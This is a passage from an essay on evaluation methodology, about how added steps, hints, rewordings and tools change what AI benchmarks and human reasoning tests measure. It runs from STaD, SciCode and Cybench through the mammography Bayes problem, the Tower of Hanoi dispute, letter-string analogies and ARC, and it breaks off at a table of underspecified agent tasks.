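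"Intrinsic" is a strong word for the second column, because the prompt gives the model more than correct results. Each prerequisite is a question with its answer, so the model also learns which questions to ask, and that is a large part of the plan. The results with wrong answers provide some evidence that this matters. On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with wrong answers to the prerequisites than with nothing, though on perception and spatial tasks every model did worse, as one would expect. On the cognitive tasks, the wrong answers probably helped by showing the model how to divide the problem, and Hu, Potetz and colleagues also suggest that they act as a scaffold. A fourth state, with the questions supplied and the answers left blank, would have measured how much the plan helps on its own.

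The same experiments show that one intermediate answer can be nearly as much help as all of them. Supplying only the most useful prerequisite captured 84 per cent of the gain from supplying every one. In one task with six unit tasks, the right answer to a single early question raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65. The paper expresses such effects as an *S-Score*, which is the share of failures that the supplied answer recovers:

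(0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.52

This is a minimum, because the supplied answer may also have turned some successes into failures. If it did so in 5 of every 100 attempts, it must have turned 43 of the 73 failures, or 59 per cent, into successes to reach 65. A companion measure, the *N-Score*, is the share of successes achieved with every prerequisite correct that are lost when one prerequisite is left out or made wrong.

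An evaluator can't find the most useful prerequisite by looking for the one the model does worst. On tasks with many prerequisites, choosing the most useful one kept 76 per cent of the full gain, while choosing the one the model does worst kept 36 per cent. So a clarification that mentions just one intermediate result may help the model almost as much as a complete list of steps, and it may be hard to tell in advance which result would do so.

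### Giving away one answer at a time

*STaD* (Scaffolded Task Design), by An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), adds the help gradually. One of its examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. To find her daily earnings, the model has to add the eggs she uses (7), subtract them from 16 (9) and multiply by the price ($18). The first variant of the problem includes the number of eggs she uses, and the second also includes the number left. If a model fails the original and the first variant but passes the second, the IBM team concludes that it can multiply but can't combine the subtraction with the multiplication.

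A larger "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided the items into steps, worked out the intermediate answers and wrote the variants. An item with *K* steps has *K* − 1 variants, since the last step would give away the final answer. The team kept an item only if the teacher could solve every variant. They then tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, on a harder set of mathematics problems called Math-Hard, and on ToT Arithmetic, which involves dates, times and schedules. Unaided, the models solved 78 to 94 per cent of the GSM8K items, 25 to 46 per cent of Math-Hard and 18 to 46 per cent of ToT Arithmetic. Scores rose on all three with help, but least on GSM8K, where the high unaided scores left the least room for improvement.

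The variants reveal differences between models with similar overall scores. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B both solved about 32 per cent of the ToT items. On one recurring type of problem, finding overlapping free times and counting the possible meeting slots, Qwen failed 23 per cent of items even when given every available step, while Granite failed 8 per cent.

An and colleagues are right that the gains don't show improved capability, which is an important point. They also write that an item which becomes solvable with help reveals a missing intermediate skill. This is less secure, because the helped score generously counts an item as solved if any of its variants produces the right answer. The original wording gets one attempt, and an item with five steps gets four more. The models retake only the items they failed, so lucky successes stay in the score.

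In the sales example, three unaided attempts help more than the full list of steps. The system succeeds 31 per cent of the time in one unaided attempt and 51 per cent of the time in one attempt with the list, but it will succeed at least once in three independent unaided attempts 67 per cent of the time. The models in the STaD experiment always gave their most probable answer, so repeating the same prompt would have changed nothing. Each variant is a new prompt, however, and may change a borderline answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

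The team's control experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. They took ToT items that three of the models had failed at first and then solved with help, between 515 and 616 per model, and replaced the intermediate answers with placeholders such as "[VALUE]". The models solved 7.6, 14.4 and 13.3 per cent of them, an average of 11.8. If each variant gave an independent 11.8 per cent chance of success, models given three or four variants would solve between 31 and 40 per cent of the items they had failed, without seeing any intermediate answers. The real figure is probably lower, since variants of one item resemble each other and the control used only items that had responded to help. Applying the rule requires a comparison with the same number of reworded attempts at the original items, which the paper doesn't report.

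The control rules out the new sentence structure as the cause of the improvement. The team presents it as evidence that the effect of scaffolding is distinct from leaked information, but the drop from 100 to about 12 per cent shows that the models needed the intermediate answers, and those answers are information about the solution. Both the 100 and the original score of 0 follow from how the team selected the items, which the models had failed without help and solved with it. The placeholders may also understate the value of the plan, since a small model could find a sentence about "[VALUE] eggs" more confusing than helpful.

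In another check, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the intermediate steps and their answers without the question. The model still produced the correct final answer for 99 per cent of the ToT and Math-Hard items and 88 per cent of the GSM8K ones. This shows, as the team argues, that the steps cover the whole problem. It also means that a strong model hardly needs the question once it has the steps and their answers.

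A list of steps also fixes one route to a solution when there may be several. When the team repeated the analysis with Opus 4.6 as the teacher, the two teachers agreed on average on about 3.7 of the five most common sticking points for each model. The agreement is decent, but the skill a model appears to lack depends partly on which teacher divided the problem.

### Benchmarks with the steps built in

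SciCode and Cybench, both from 2024, put divided problems into regular use. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides 80 programming problems from scientific research into 338 subproblems. In its standard setup, a model writes code for each subproblem in turn, building on its own earlier code, and solves the main problem only if every part is correct. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0 per cent of the subproblems and 4.6 per cent of the main problems.

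SciCode lists breaking complex problems into simpler ones among the skills it tests, but its prompts already contain the subproblems. The main-problem score corresponds to the 0.51 in the sales example. SciCode also varies whether models receive correct solutions to the earlier subproblems, which removes the need to carry their own results forward, and whether they receive scientific background written by experts. With the background, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's main-problem score rose to 12.3 per cent.

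A later audit, *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), found 263 defects in the 65 test problems, of which 192 made the tests reject correct work. The largest group of scientific defects, 77 in all, were conventions that the prompt left open. In one, a method for rewriting a table of numbers as the product of two others ends with an optional operation that flips some signs without changing the product. The prompt didn't say whether to perform it, and the tests accepted only solutions that did. Under the ideal-solver criterion, telling the solver which version to produce is clarification.

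Such gaps do more harm when a task is divided into steps, because each graded step needs its own specification and one faulty step is enough to fail the whole problem. The 192 defects affected 54 per cent of the steps but 91 per cent of the main problems. After the corrections, twelve recent models' scores on the main problems rose from 9–27 per cent to 69–92 per cent. The auditors maintain that the corrections didn't make the science easier, but they acknowledge that they did all the reviewing themselves, so nobody outside the team has checked whether any added sentence helps with the method.

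The corrected benchmark can also be used to test the assumption that steps fail independently. Without the expert background, GPT-5.5 passed 82.6 per cent of the steps and solved 65.6 per cent of the problems. If its steps had failed independently, it would have solved between 38 and 47 per cent of problems with four or five steps, which is about the average length. Some of the difference arises because many problems are shorter, but the failures were probably also concentrated in a few hard problems. Multiplying step scores, as in the sales example, can therefore underestimate how often a system solves whole problems.

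With the background, GPT-5.5's score on main problems was 90.6 per cent. Hu, Deng and colleagues looked at 31 steps that most of their three chosen models failed without the background and passed with it, and their cases show that "background" mixes several kinds of help:

- For a problem about particles held in place by light, it walks through the derivation of an energy formula. Without it, the three models produced three formulas that contradicted each other. This is help with the method.
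- For a problem about simulating flows, the prompt had already stated an unusual form of the equations, and all three models replaced it with the textbook form. The background repeats the unusual form where the model needs it. A clerk could have copied it there, so this is help with reading.
- For a problem about light scattering, it supplies a specialised fact, that a certain change in momentum is twice the value the models assumed. Whether to supply it depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge of physics.

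The original experiments and the audit both include the list of subproblems whether or not they provide the background, so neither measures how much the list itself helps.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) measures how dividing a task into steps affects success. It uses 40 tasks from security competitions in which teams break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each task runs in two modes. In *unguided* mode, the model receives the goal and the files. In *subtask* mode, it answers a series of questions, the last of which asks for the flag. Because the last question is the same as the unguided goal, the evaluator can compare success on it in the two modes. A separate score counts the fraction of all the questions that the model answers correctly.

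One task is a login page protected by one-time passwords. Its five questions ask for the file with the leaked account details, the file with the flaw that lets an attacker bypass the one-time password, the faulty operator in `google2fa.php`, the type of value that gets past the check, and the flag. In the published run, GPT-4o got the second question wrong. The answer was `google2fa.php`, which the third question names. GPT-4o got the last three questions right, so it scored 4 out of 5 on the questions and full marks for the guided task.

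The questions thus gave the plan, stated an earlier result, and corrected a mistake the model had made, which covers all three things that division can remove from a task. Each question also has its own allowance of actions, so a guided run may get more actions in total than an unguided one. Cybench's guided score is therefore closest to the bottom row of the sales table for some questions and to the middle row for others, depending on how much each question reveals about the one before. Without guidance, the four models that solved anything difficult completed tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. Those models are now more than two years old.

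### Scoring the plan and the work separately

Newer tests try to separate planning from execution more cleanly, especially in robotics, where a program can supply either one. In one condition of *PAIR* (2026), a test of household robots, a program with access to the simulator issues the correct steps one at a time, and the model controls the robot's movements. In another, the model chooses the steps and scripted movements carry them out. When both the steps and the movements are supplied, the robots complete all 40 episodes. This confirms that the plans and scripts work, so any lower score is due to the part the model had to do.

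The first condition in this design gives more than a plan, because the program also sends the robot back to an earlier step if something undoes its effect. A list of steps doesn't provide this recovery unless something monitors its execution. In *LERa* (2025), a study of how robots change their plans, the baseline agents had a complete, correct plan and near-perfect movements, but if an action failed they went on to the next. In two simulated environments, they succeeded every time as long as the scene stayed the same, and failed when a change in the scene made an action impossible.

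Supplying a plan sometimes adds almost nothing to the score. In *LogLook* (2026), a robot system that planned its own subgoals completed 655 of 800 episodes, and one that received the correct subgoals from the simulator completed 658. In one set of 52 failures, 35 came from planning the arm's movement, which no list of subgoals would have fixed. Only running both versions could show that listing the steps barely raised the score here.

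Planning is harder to score without execution. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has a language model judge each step of a plan against a reference, and it accepts valid plans that differ from the reference. This avoids penalising a good plan for a broken website, but because nobody carries the plan out, the score depends on the judge's accuracy. In *OrchBench*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) replace the judge with a simulator that works out how well a plan for several cooperating agents would perform. They found that passing on the important information mattered more than adding agents, which agrees with the idea that carrying results forward is a skill of its own. But the planner in OrchBench is given a diagram of the subtasks and their dependencies, so it has to assign the subtasks but doesn't have to identify them.

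### When the steps belong to the job

These results are a good reason to report scores both with and without the steps. The difference between the two shows how much the system depends on someone else to plan. As with any hint, which score matters more depends on whether a skilled person will be working with the system. For a fair comparison, both versions should allow the same number of attempts and the same total number of actions. Evaluators should report a third score for any version that also supplies correct intermediate answers, because it leaves the system less to do. Adding help gradually shows in more detail how much the system needs.

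The objection is that in many jobs the steps are part of the request. A laboratory technician works from a protocol and a mechanic from an inspection sheet. The manager in the sales example might well have written: "Take off the returns, convert everything to pounds at the rate on the day of sale, then add it up by region." If a system will receive orders like that, the unaided score of 0.31 measures its performance in a situation it will rarely meet, and it would be unfair to call the aided score of 0.51 "inflated".

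This objection is fair when real requests of that kind include the steps, which an evaluator can check by collecting some. It is much weaker when the evaluator wrote the list after watching systems fail, because the list then reflects those failures and not the job. Even when the list comes from a real work order, the score measures only how well the system follows instructions, so the evaluator shouldn't report it as evidence that the system can organise the work. The same issue arises when software divides the work for the system without changing the request, as when a harness has a model solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle one move per call.

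A work order may also mix hints about how to solve the task with details that define the right answer. "Convert everything to pounds" is a hint, since an ideal solver would know that it can't add dollars to euros. "At the rate on the day of sale" helps define the answer, because month-end rates might put a different region first. If the evaluator deletes the whole list to get an unaided score, some of the drop will come from systems that chose a reasonable exchange rate and got the wrong region. The unaided version should therefore keep the rate and leave out the rest.

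## Rewordings that do part of the work or call on another skill

A rewrite can keep the question in one piece, with the same correct answer, but let the solver reach that answer with a different skill. This *change of construct* is harder to notice than a list of steps added to the item. Turning the nugget puzzle into a multiple-choice question had this effect. The best-studied case comes from psychology, where researchers have argued since the 1990s about a question on breast cancer screening.

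### Eight women out of 103

In the usual version of the question, the probability that a woman of forty who attends routine screening has breast cancer is 1 per cent. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram (the X-ray used for screening) is 80 per cent. If she doesn't, it is 9.6 per cent. A woman tests positive. What is the probability that she has cancer?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives about 7.8 per cent:

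(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Most people guess far higher. In one early study, 95 of 100 physicians put the figure between 70 and 80 per cent.

The same facts can be written as counts. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and the 8 with cancer are again about 7.8 per cent of them.

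Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this type. They wrote four versions of each problem, and each student answered two of the four, a week apart. An answer counted only if it was right and the student's written working showed a valid way of reaching it.

| Wording | Figures in the mammography problem | Calculation left to the solver | Correct, all 15 problems |
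|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, separate | 1%, 80%, 9.6% | Multiply twice, add, divide | 16% |
| Percentages, combined | 10.3% test positive; 0.8% have cancer and test positive | Divide | 28% |
| Counts, separate | 10 in 1,000; 8 in 10; 95 in 990 | Add, divide | 46% |
| Counts, combined | 103 in 1,000 test positive; 8 in 1,000 have cancer and test positive | Divide | 50% |

Whoever writes "95 out of 990" has already multiplied 990 by 9.6 per cent, so the solver doesn't have to. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage themselves explain the effect by saying that counts need fewer operations, and on whole numbers. All four wordings contain enough information to determine the answer, so an ideal solver would gain nothing from the change, but the third and fourth spare an ordinary solver most of the calculation.

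The critics disagreed about what the counts contribute. Lewis and Keren tried different counts, in which 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive and 100 of every 1,000 without it do. People did worse with these than with the counts in the table. Lewis and Keren concluded that the help comes from joint statements, such as "8 women have cancer and test positive", whether or not they are counts. In *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) replied that the new counts leave out how rare cancer is, so the solver has to multiply that rate back in. They also pointed to the second row of the table, which has joint statements in percentages. If joint statements were the whole explanation, that row should match the fourth, but it is 22 points lower.

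That is a good reply, but the fourth row has another advantage. In the percentage versions, the solver has to give the probability that one woman has cancer, and the blank is followed by a percentage sign. In the count versions, the solver reads about a new group of women who have all tested positive and has to say how many of them have cancer, filling in "___ out of ___". The solver therefore learns from the question which group to count from and that the answer is one number of women out of another. Girotto and Gonzalez made a similar argument in 2001. In their experiments, people also did well with probabilities, provided the wording made it easy to see one group inside another and the question pointed to the right group.

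Errors in the final division can't explain the difference between the rows, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage ignored them and accepted answers left as fractions. They didn't want to test basic arithmetic, so they graded leniently instead of changing the wording.

Even the easiest version tests whether students know which group to divide by. Half of the answers to it were wrong, and the most common mistake, in 97 of 446 answers, was to give the joint figure, 8 in 1,000. These students had not seen that they needed to divide by the number of women who tested positive. The percentage version tests that too, but the solver must first work out the groups, which a wording in counts provides. Solvers can work out the groups without knowing the theorem. One participant drew a beam to stand for all the possible cases, cut a piece off one end for the rare condition, trimmed both parts according to the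 test's hit rate and false alarm rate, and compared what was left.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give a principled defence of their rewording. If a pocket calculator returns garbage when given Roman numerals, that doesn't show it can't multiply, because its procedure works on a different notation. Similarly, they argue, people learned about risk by counting cases long before anyone invented percentages, so a failure with percentages doesn't show that the mind can't reason in a Bayesian way. On this view, handling percentages is a task demand, or *side demand*, outside the skill under test, and removing it doesn't change what the test is meant to measure.

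Whether percentages are a side demand depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the claim is that people have no Bayesian procedure at all, the defence works, and the results with counts refute the claim. But a hospital might want to know whether its doctors can interpret the figures they actually receive, which are mostly percentages. In a study of 48 physicians with an average of 14 years in practice, 8 per cent got close to the right answer for mammography when given probabilities and 46 per cent when given counts. The first figure is the relevant one for this hospital, and the second shows what it could gain by changing its leaflets.

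A counselling session that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe illustrates the same point. A counsellor told a man at low risk that about 0.1 per cent of men like him had HIV and that the HIV test was right 99.9 per cent of the time, for infected and uninfected people alike. When the man asked how likely he was to be infected if he tested positive, the counsellor said 99.9 per cent. In counts, about one in 1,000 such men is infected and tests positive, and about one of the other 999 also tests positive, so the chance is about one in two. A capability test that gave the figures as counts would have shown the counsellor's employer that he could do the reasoning, but his client needed him to do it from percentages.

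The effect of such a rewrite also varies between items that look alike. Mellers and McGraw found that counts gave almost no advantage in a problem about a taxi and an eyewitness, and they suspected that counts help only when some event is rare. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage rechecked their 15 problems and found the same result for the taxi problem but not for the others with common events, and they couldn't explain the difference. Researchers have come to agree that such counts help, but they still disagreed about why when Navarrete and Mandel collected work on the subject in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016).

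### The Tower of Hanoi in four versions

A similar dispute over AI systems began in June 2025. It involved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player must move the smaller *n* − 1 out of the way, then move the largest, then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the minimum for *n* discs is 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

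In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles to study reasoning models, which write out long private working before they answer. Their prompt stated the rules, showed a solution for three discs and asked for the complete list of moves. A simulator replayed the list, and any wrong move made the answer fail. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, among others. Claude was almost perfect on five discs, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and then fell to zero. The researchers concluded that such models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

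Adding discs makes the list of moves longer without making any single move harder to choose. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, it will complete five discs in 73 per cent of attempts, seven discs in 28 per cent, eight in 8 per cent, and ten almost never. A graph of these scores would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

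Shojaee and colleagues have two answers to this. First, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight discs when they had it always choose its most probable next word. That rules out random variation as the cause, but the most probable word can be wrong too, and those errors also add up over a long list. Their second answer is better. Claude's first error often came before move 50 with twelve discs, but it got past move 100 with ten. If the chance of an error were the same at every move, the first error should come at about the same point in both puzzles.

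In a second condition, the researchers added the solution method to the prompt as recursive pseudocode, a mixture of programming and plain English. This brought no improvement, and the models collapsed at about the same size as before. The researchers had expected a large improvement, because carrying out a method should take less work than finding one.

The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models probably knew the method already and gained little from being told it. After a critic raised this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap ends along a row. The added algorithm didn't help there either. But the algorithm they print for that puzzle is a search, in which the model tries each possible move for each piece and backs up after a dead end. Unlike the Hanoi procedure, it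 doesn't specify the next move, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution. The second puzzle therefore doesn't show that models fail when they only have to carry out prescribed steps.

Within days Lawsen (2025) published a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen asked several models for a shorter answer, a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", each in under 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

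A written list for 15 discs would have 32,767 moves and take more than 300,000 tokens, five times what Shojaee and colleagues allowed. So the comment is right that large puzzles can't be answered in the original format. But this doesn't show that length caused the collapse, which came at seven to nine discs, because eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early without reaching the limit, quoting one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50. A model that had only stopped early would have left a short list of correct moves.

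Later work supports them on that point. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer used up its allowance of 30,000 tokens, and concludes that length wasn't the main limit. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt at seven discs by Qwen3-4B, a small model. After 22 correct moves, the model lost track of the discs and made illegal moves until move 63, when it stated that all the discs had arrived. Seven discs need 127 moves, and 63 is the number for six.

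The Lua version tests whether a model knows the recursive method and can put it into code, since the software that runs the function, rather than the model, makes all 32,767 moves. Lawsen's closing line contrasts reasoning with typing, but listing the moves by hand also requires keeping track of every disc. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs for this reason. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand although software could do it. They also doubt that a model that can't carry out a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a partial counterexample, since it failed the long lists but wrote the program, though possibly from memory. A variant with an unfamiliar rule, such as a peg that certain discs may not touch, would be a fairer test of whether a model can work out a program.

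The comment also reports two faults that evaluators can repair without changing the skill under test. In a river-crossing puzzle, the larger versions had no solution with the boat provided, so every model failed them. Shojaee and colleagues removed those versions and observed that models already failed with three pairs of passengers, which takes only 11 moves. In a block-stacking puzzle, the prompt required the shortest solution but the simulator accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the prompt attempted a harder problem than the one being graded.

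### Twenty discs, one move at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) kept the moves, unlike Lawsen, but divided them up. Its system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, to solve the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next move. The procedure is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns the move and the new position, and the harness passes them to the next call. The harness discards any reply that is too long or badly formatted, and keeps asking about the same position until one answer is three votes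 ahead of every other.

Voting accounts for much of the success. If each reply is right with probability *p*, and errors on separate calls are independent, then a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability at least

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and no voting, a run of a million moves would essentially never succeed. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of an error at each move to about one in a billion, so the run succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time.

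The model still has to apply a stated rule to a stated position, which is not trivial. In one published reply, the smallest disc sat on top of disc 2, so the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disc was to put disc 3 on disc 8. The model listed disc 2 as free to move, found three "only legal moves" and argued with itself until it ran out of space. Still, the model doesn't have to find a method, remember the history or notice its own errors. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they gave the strategy to every call to separate carrying out instructions from having insights, and that both matter.

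| Version | Who supplies the method | Who carries out the moves | Result | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of moves | The model | The model, in one reply | Collapse from seven or eight discs | Knowing a method and following it for hundreds of moves without a slip |
| Full list, algorithm in the prompt | The prompt | The model, in one reply | About the same | Following a given method for hundreds of moves |
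| Lua function | The model | The software that runs it | 15 discs, few trials | Knowing a method and writing it as code |
| One move per call | The prompt | The model, with the harness passing on positions and counting votes | 20 discs | Applying a given rule once |

The prompts in the second and fourth rows both supply a method, with opposite results. The recursive procedure in the second row requires the solver to remember which of many nested subproblems are unfinished. The clockwise rule in the fourth needs only the last move and the current position. It also settles a detail the solver would otherwise have to work out, since the rule takes the stack to the third peg only when the number of discs is even. Two prompts can therefore both "give the algorithm" and still leave very different amounts of work. The experiments also differ in model, voting and reply length, so they don't show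 which difference mattered most. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate for a single move hardly changed as they added discs. This suggests that the models in the first row struggled to keep going and that larger puzzles weren't harder for them to understand.

Some versions fall in between. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had a model solve the puzzle in stages of a fixed number of moves. The model still failed beyond a certain puzzle size, often in an early stage, so shorter replies alone didn't remove the limit. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) uses the puzzle to test a multi-agent system. It sets aside solutions by code at the outset, because the aim is to see whether the system can reason correctly over a long series of actions. Most of the confusion in the dispute would have been avoided if the first paper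 had described what it was testing that narrowly. A fair summary of the results is that models can't reliably write out several hundred dependent moves in one reply, which is a much weaker claim than that their reasoning collapses.

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable runs on 2026 models seem to have appeared. The point at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed is therefore a poor guide to current systems. The differences between the four versions would apply to any model. A current agent that can write and run code would turn the first version into the third unless the evaluator forbade it.

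### Counting along an unfamiliar alphabet

An older argument about letter-string analogies concerned whether a test-taker may use a tool for part of the work. In 2023 the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve such analogies without training on them. In a typical item, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the test-taker has to change *i j k l* in the same way. The answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward by one.

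Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting, since the ordinary alphabet appears throughout its training data. They altered the alphabet and found that the claim about GPT-3 might not hold. Lewis and Mitchell raised the same objection using shuffled alphabets. For example, an item might give an alphabet that begins *m q a t c z e* and change *m q a* to *m q t*. Then *t c z* should change to *t c e*. The pattern is the same as in the ordinary alphabet, but the solver has to look up what follows *z* in an order it has never seen.

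Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They reproduced the drop, with GPT-4 by itself doing clearly worse than people on shuffled alphabets. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, they found no significant difference between it and the human participants. GPT-4 used the code only to turn letters into their positions in the new alphabet. Webb and colleagues attribute the drop to a side demand, counting along a list, which language models are bad at. They argue that GPT-4 could handle the analogy once it had help with the counting.

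This argument has a good deal in its favour. Hodel and West tested people mainly to confirm that their problems were valid, but a problem that is fair to people can still place a side demand on a model. A person finds *z* in a printed row of letters by looking, with almost no effort, while GPT-4 had to work out a position that it couldn't see in the same way. The form of help was also more acceptable than in the mammography problem, where the experimenters converted the percentages for the students. GPT-4 wrote the code for the conversion itself, so nobody had told it to look for positions.

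However, the conversion does more than count. Once the letters become positions, the item says that 1 2 3 changes to 1 2 4 and asks about 4 5 6. The order is now that of the whole numbers, which is at least as familiar as the alphabet. The critics had shuffled the letters to see whether the model could work in an unfamiliar order, and the tool let it work in a familiar one. If the test is meant to measure finding a relation and applying it elsewhere, that does no harm. If it is meant to measure doing so with unfamiliar material, the tool removes the difficulty that the test-makers put there on purpose. (A reader could answer that spotting a useful translation is itself a kind of analogy, and a rather good one.)

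Lewis and Mitchell later added a check in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Alongside the analogies, they asked questions that test only whether the solver has understood the made-up alphabet, and they tried alphabets of symbols as well as letters. A system that fails these questions has a problem with the side demand, so its failures on the analogies are little evidence about its analogical reasoning. Passing them doesn't rule out that problem, because a system may name the next letter correctly when that is the whole question and still lose its place when the same lookup is one part of a longer problem. The questions also don't settle the argument over the tool. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's result supports the claim that GPT-4 could find the pattern, but it leaves open whether GPT-4 could have found it without a way to turn the alphabet's order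 into numbers.

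## Tests in which working out the task is part of the skill

In a letter-string analogy, the solver has to infer the rule for changing the letters. An evaluator who added the instruction "move the last letter forward by one in the alphabet" would make the item clear but leave little to test except counting. For items like this, clarifying the task is nearly the same as scaffolding its solution, because most of what the solver has to do is work out the task.

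### Rules that nobody states

Every item in ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, requires the solver to work out the task. Each item shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by a new input whose output the solver must produce. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) specifies that one rule turns every input within an item into its output, and that people should be able to express the rule in ordinary language. The solver usually gets two attempts.

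*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) gives a simplified example. In two pairs of grids, the cells enclosed by a blue object turn yellow and a stray red cell stays the same. The new input contains a blue object of a different size and shape, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The paper's system first writes itself a hint, "fill every enclosed cavity of the blue object with yellow", and then draws the grid. If an evaluator put that hint in the prompt, the system would only have to find the cavities and colour them.

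Under the ideal-solver criterion, the sentence counts as scaffolding. If the pairs determine the rule, an ideal solver would already have worked it out from them. Evaluators can still clarify other things, such as how to write a grid as text.

The pairs sometimes fit more than one rule, and an evaluator can then clarify the item by adding another pair. Suppose that both blue objects had a cavity of one cell, exactly in the middle. "Fill the cavity" and "colour the middle cell" would both fit, but would give different answers for an object with a larger cavity. Stating the rule in words would remove the ambiguity but give away the solution. A third pair with a larger cavity would also remove it, and the solver would still have to find the rule.

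In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) tested how well written rules can replace the examples. One participant, the *describer*, saw the examples and wrote down what to expect in the input, how large the output should be and how to make it. The describer then had to solve the item, and the researchers discarded the description if the answer was wrong. Another participant, the *builder*, received only the description and a new input. The analysis covered 323 people, and at least one builder produced the right grid for 354 of the 400 items (88 per cent).

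A short text can thus replace the examples on most items. The 88 per cent counts every item for which at least one description worked, and describers could see the earlier descriptions that had passed the check, but builders produced the right grid only about half the time. People can misread a stated rule, and the describers seem to have known this. In a sample of 532 phrases from successful descriptions, three kinds were about equally common: instructions, remarks on which ideas mattered, and checks that let builders tell whether they had understood.

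Acquaviva and colleagues also gave the descriptions to a program synthesiser, which searches for a short program that does what the item requires. It solved 18 of 183 items from the examples alone, 1 from the description alone and, after extra training on language, 22 from both. With examples, the synthesiser could run each candidate program and reject those that gave the wrong output, but it could not check programs against a description in this way. A description that gave a person nearly the whole solution was therefore almost no use to the synthesiser on its own. The synthesiser dates from 2021 and interprets language far less well than current language models.

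The game divides the skill between two people, with describers finding the rule and builders applying it. An evaluator can make the same division with a single system by testing it once with only the examples and once with only the written rule. If it does much better with the rule, its main difficulty is finding rules.

### Requests with something missing

The games of ARC-AGI-3 extend this idea by making the player discover the goal. People who use AI agents often set a similar problem without intending to. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88 per cent of them, the developer described only the bug or the requested feature, sometimes with incidental details such as a link. Only 7 per cent of the items in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are that sparse.

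Several tests of how agents handle missing information take tasks with full instructions, remove some of the information, and keep the same grader. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains 285 reduced versions of tasks from three benchmarks: 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company; 100 from SWE-Bench Pro; and 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 practical computer tasks, with six reduced versions of each. Kim and colleagues reduced 381 coding items. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains reduced versions of all 500 items in SWE-bench Verified.

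| Test | How the information was removed | Who could supply it | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
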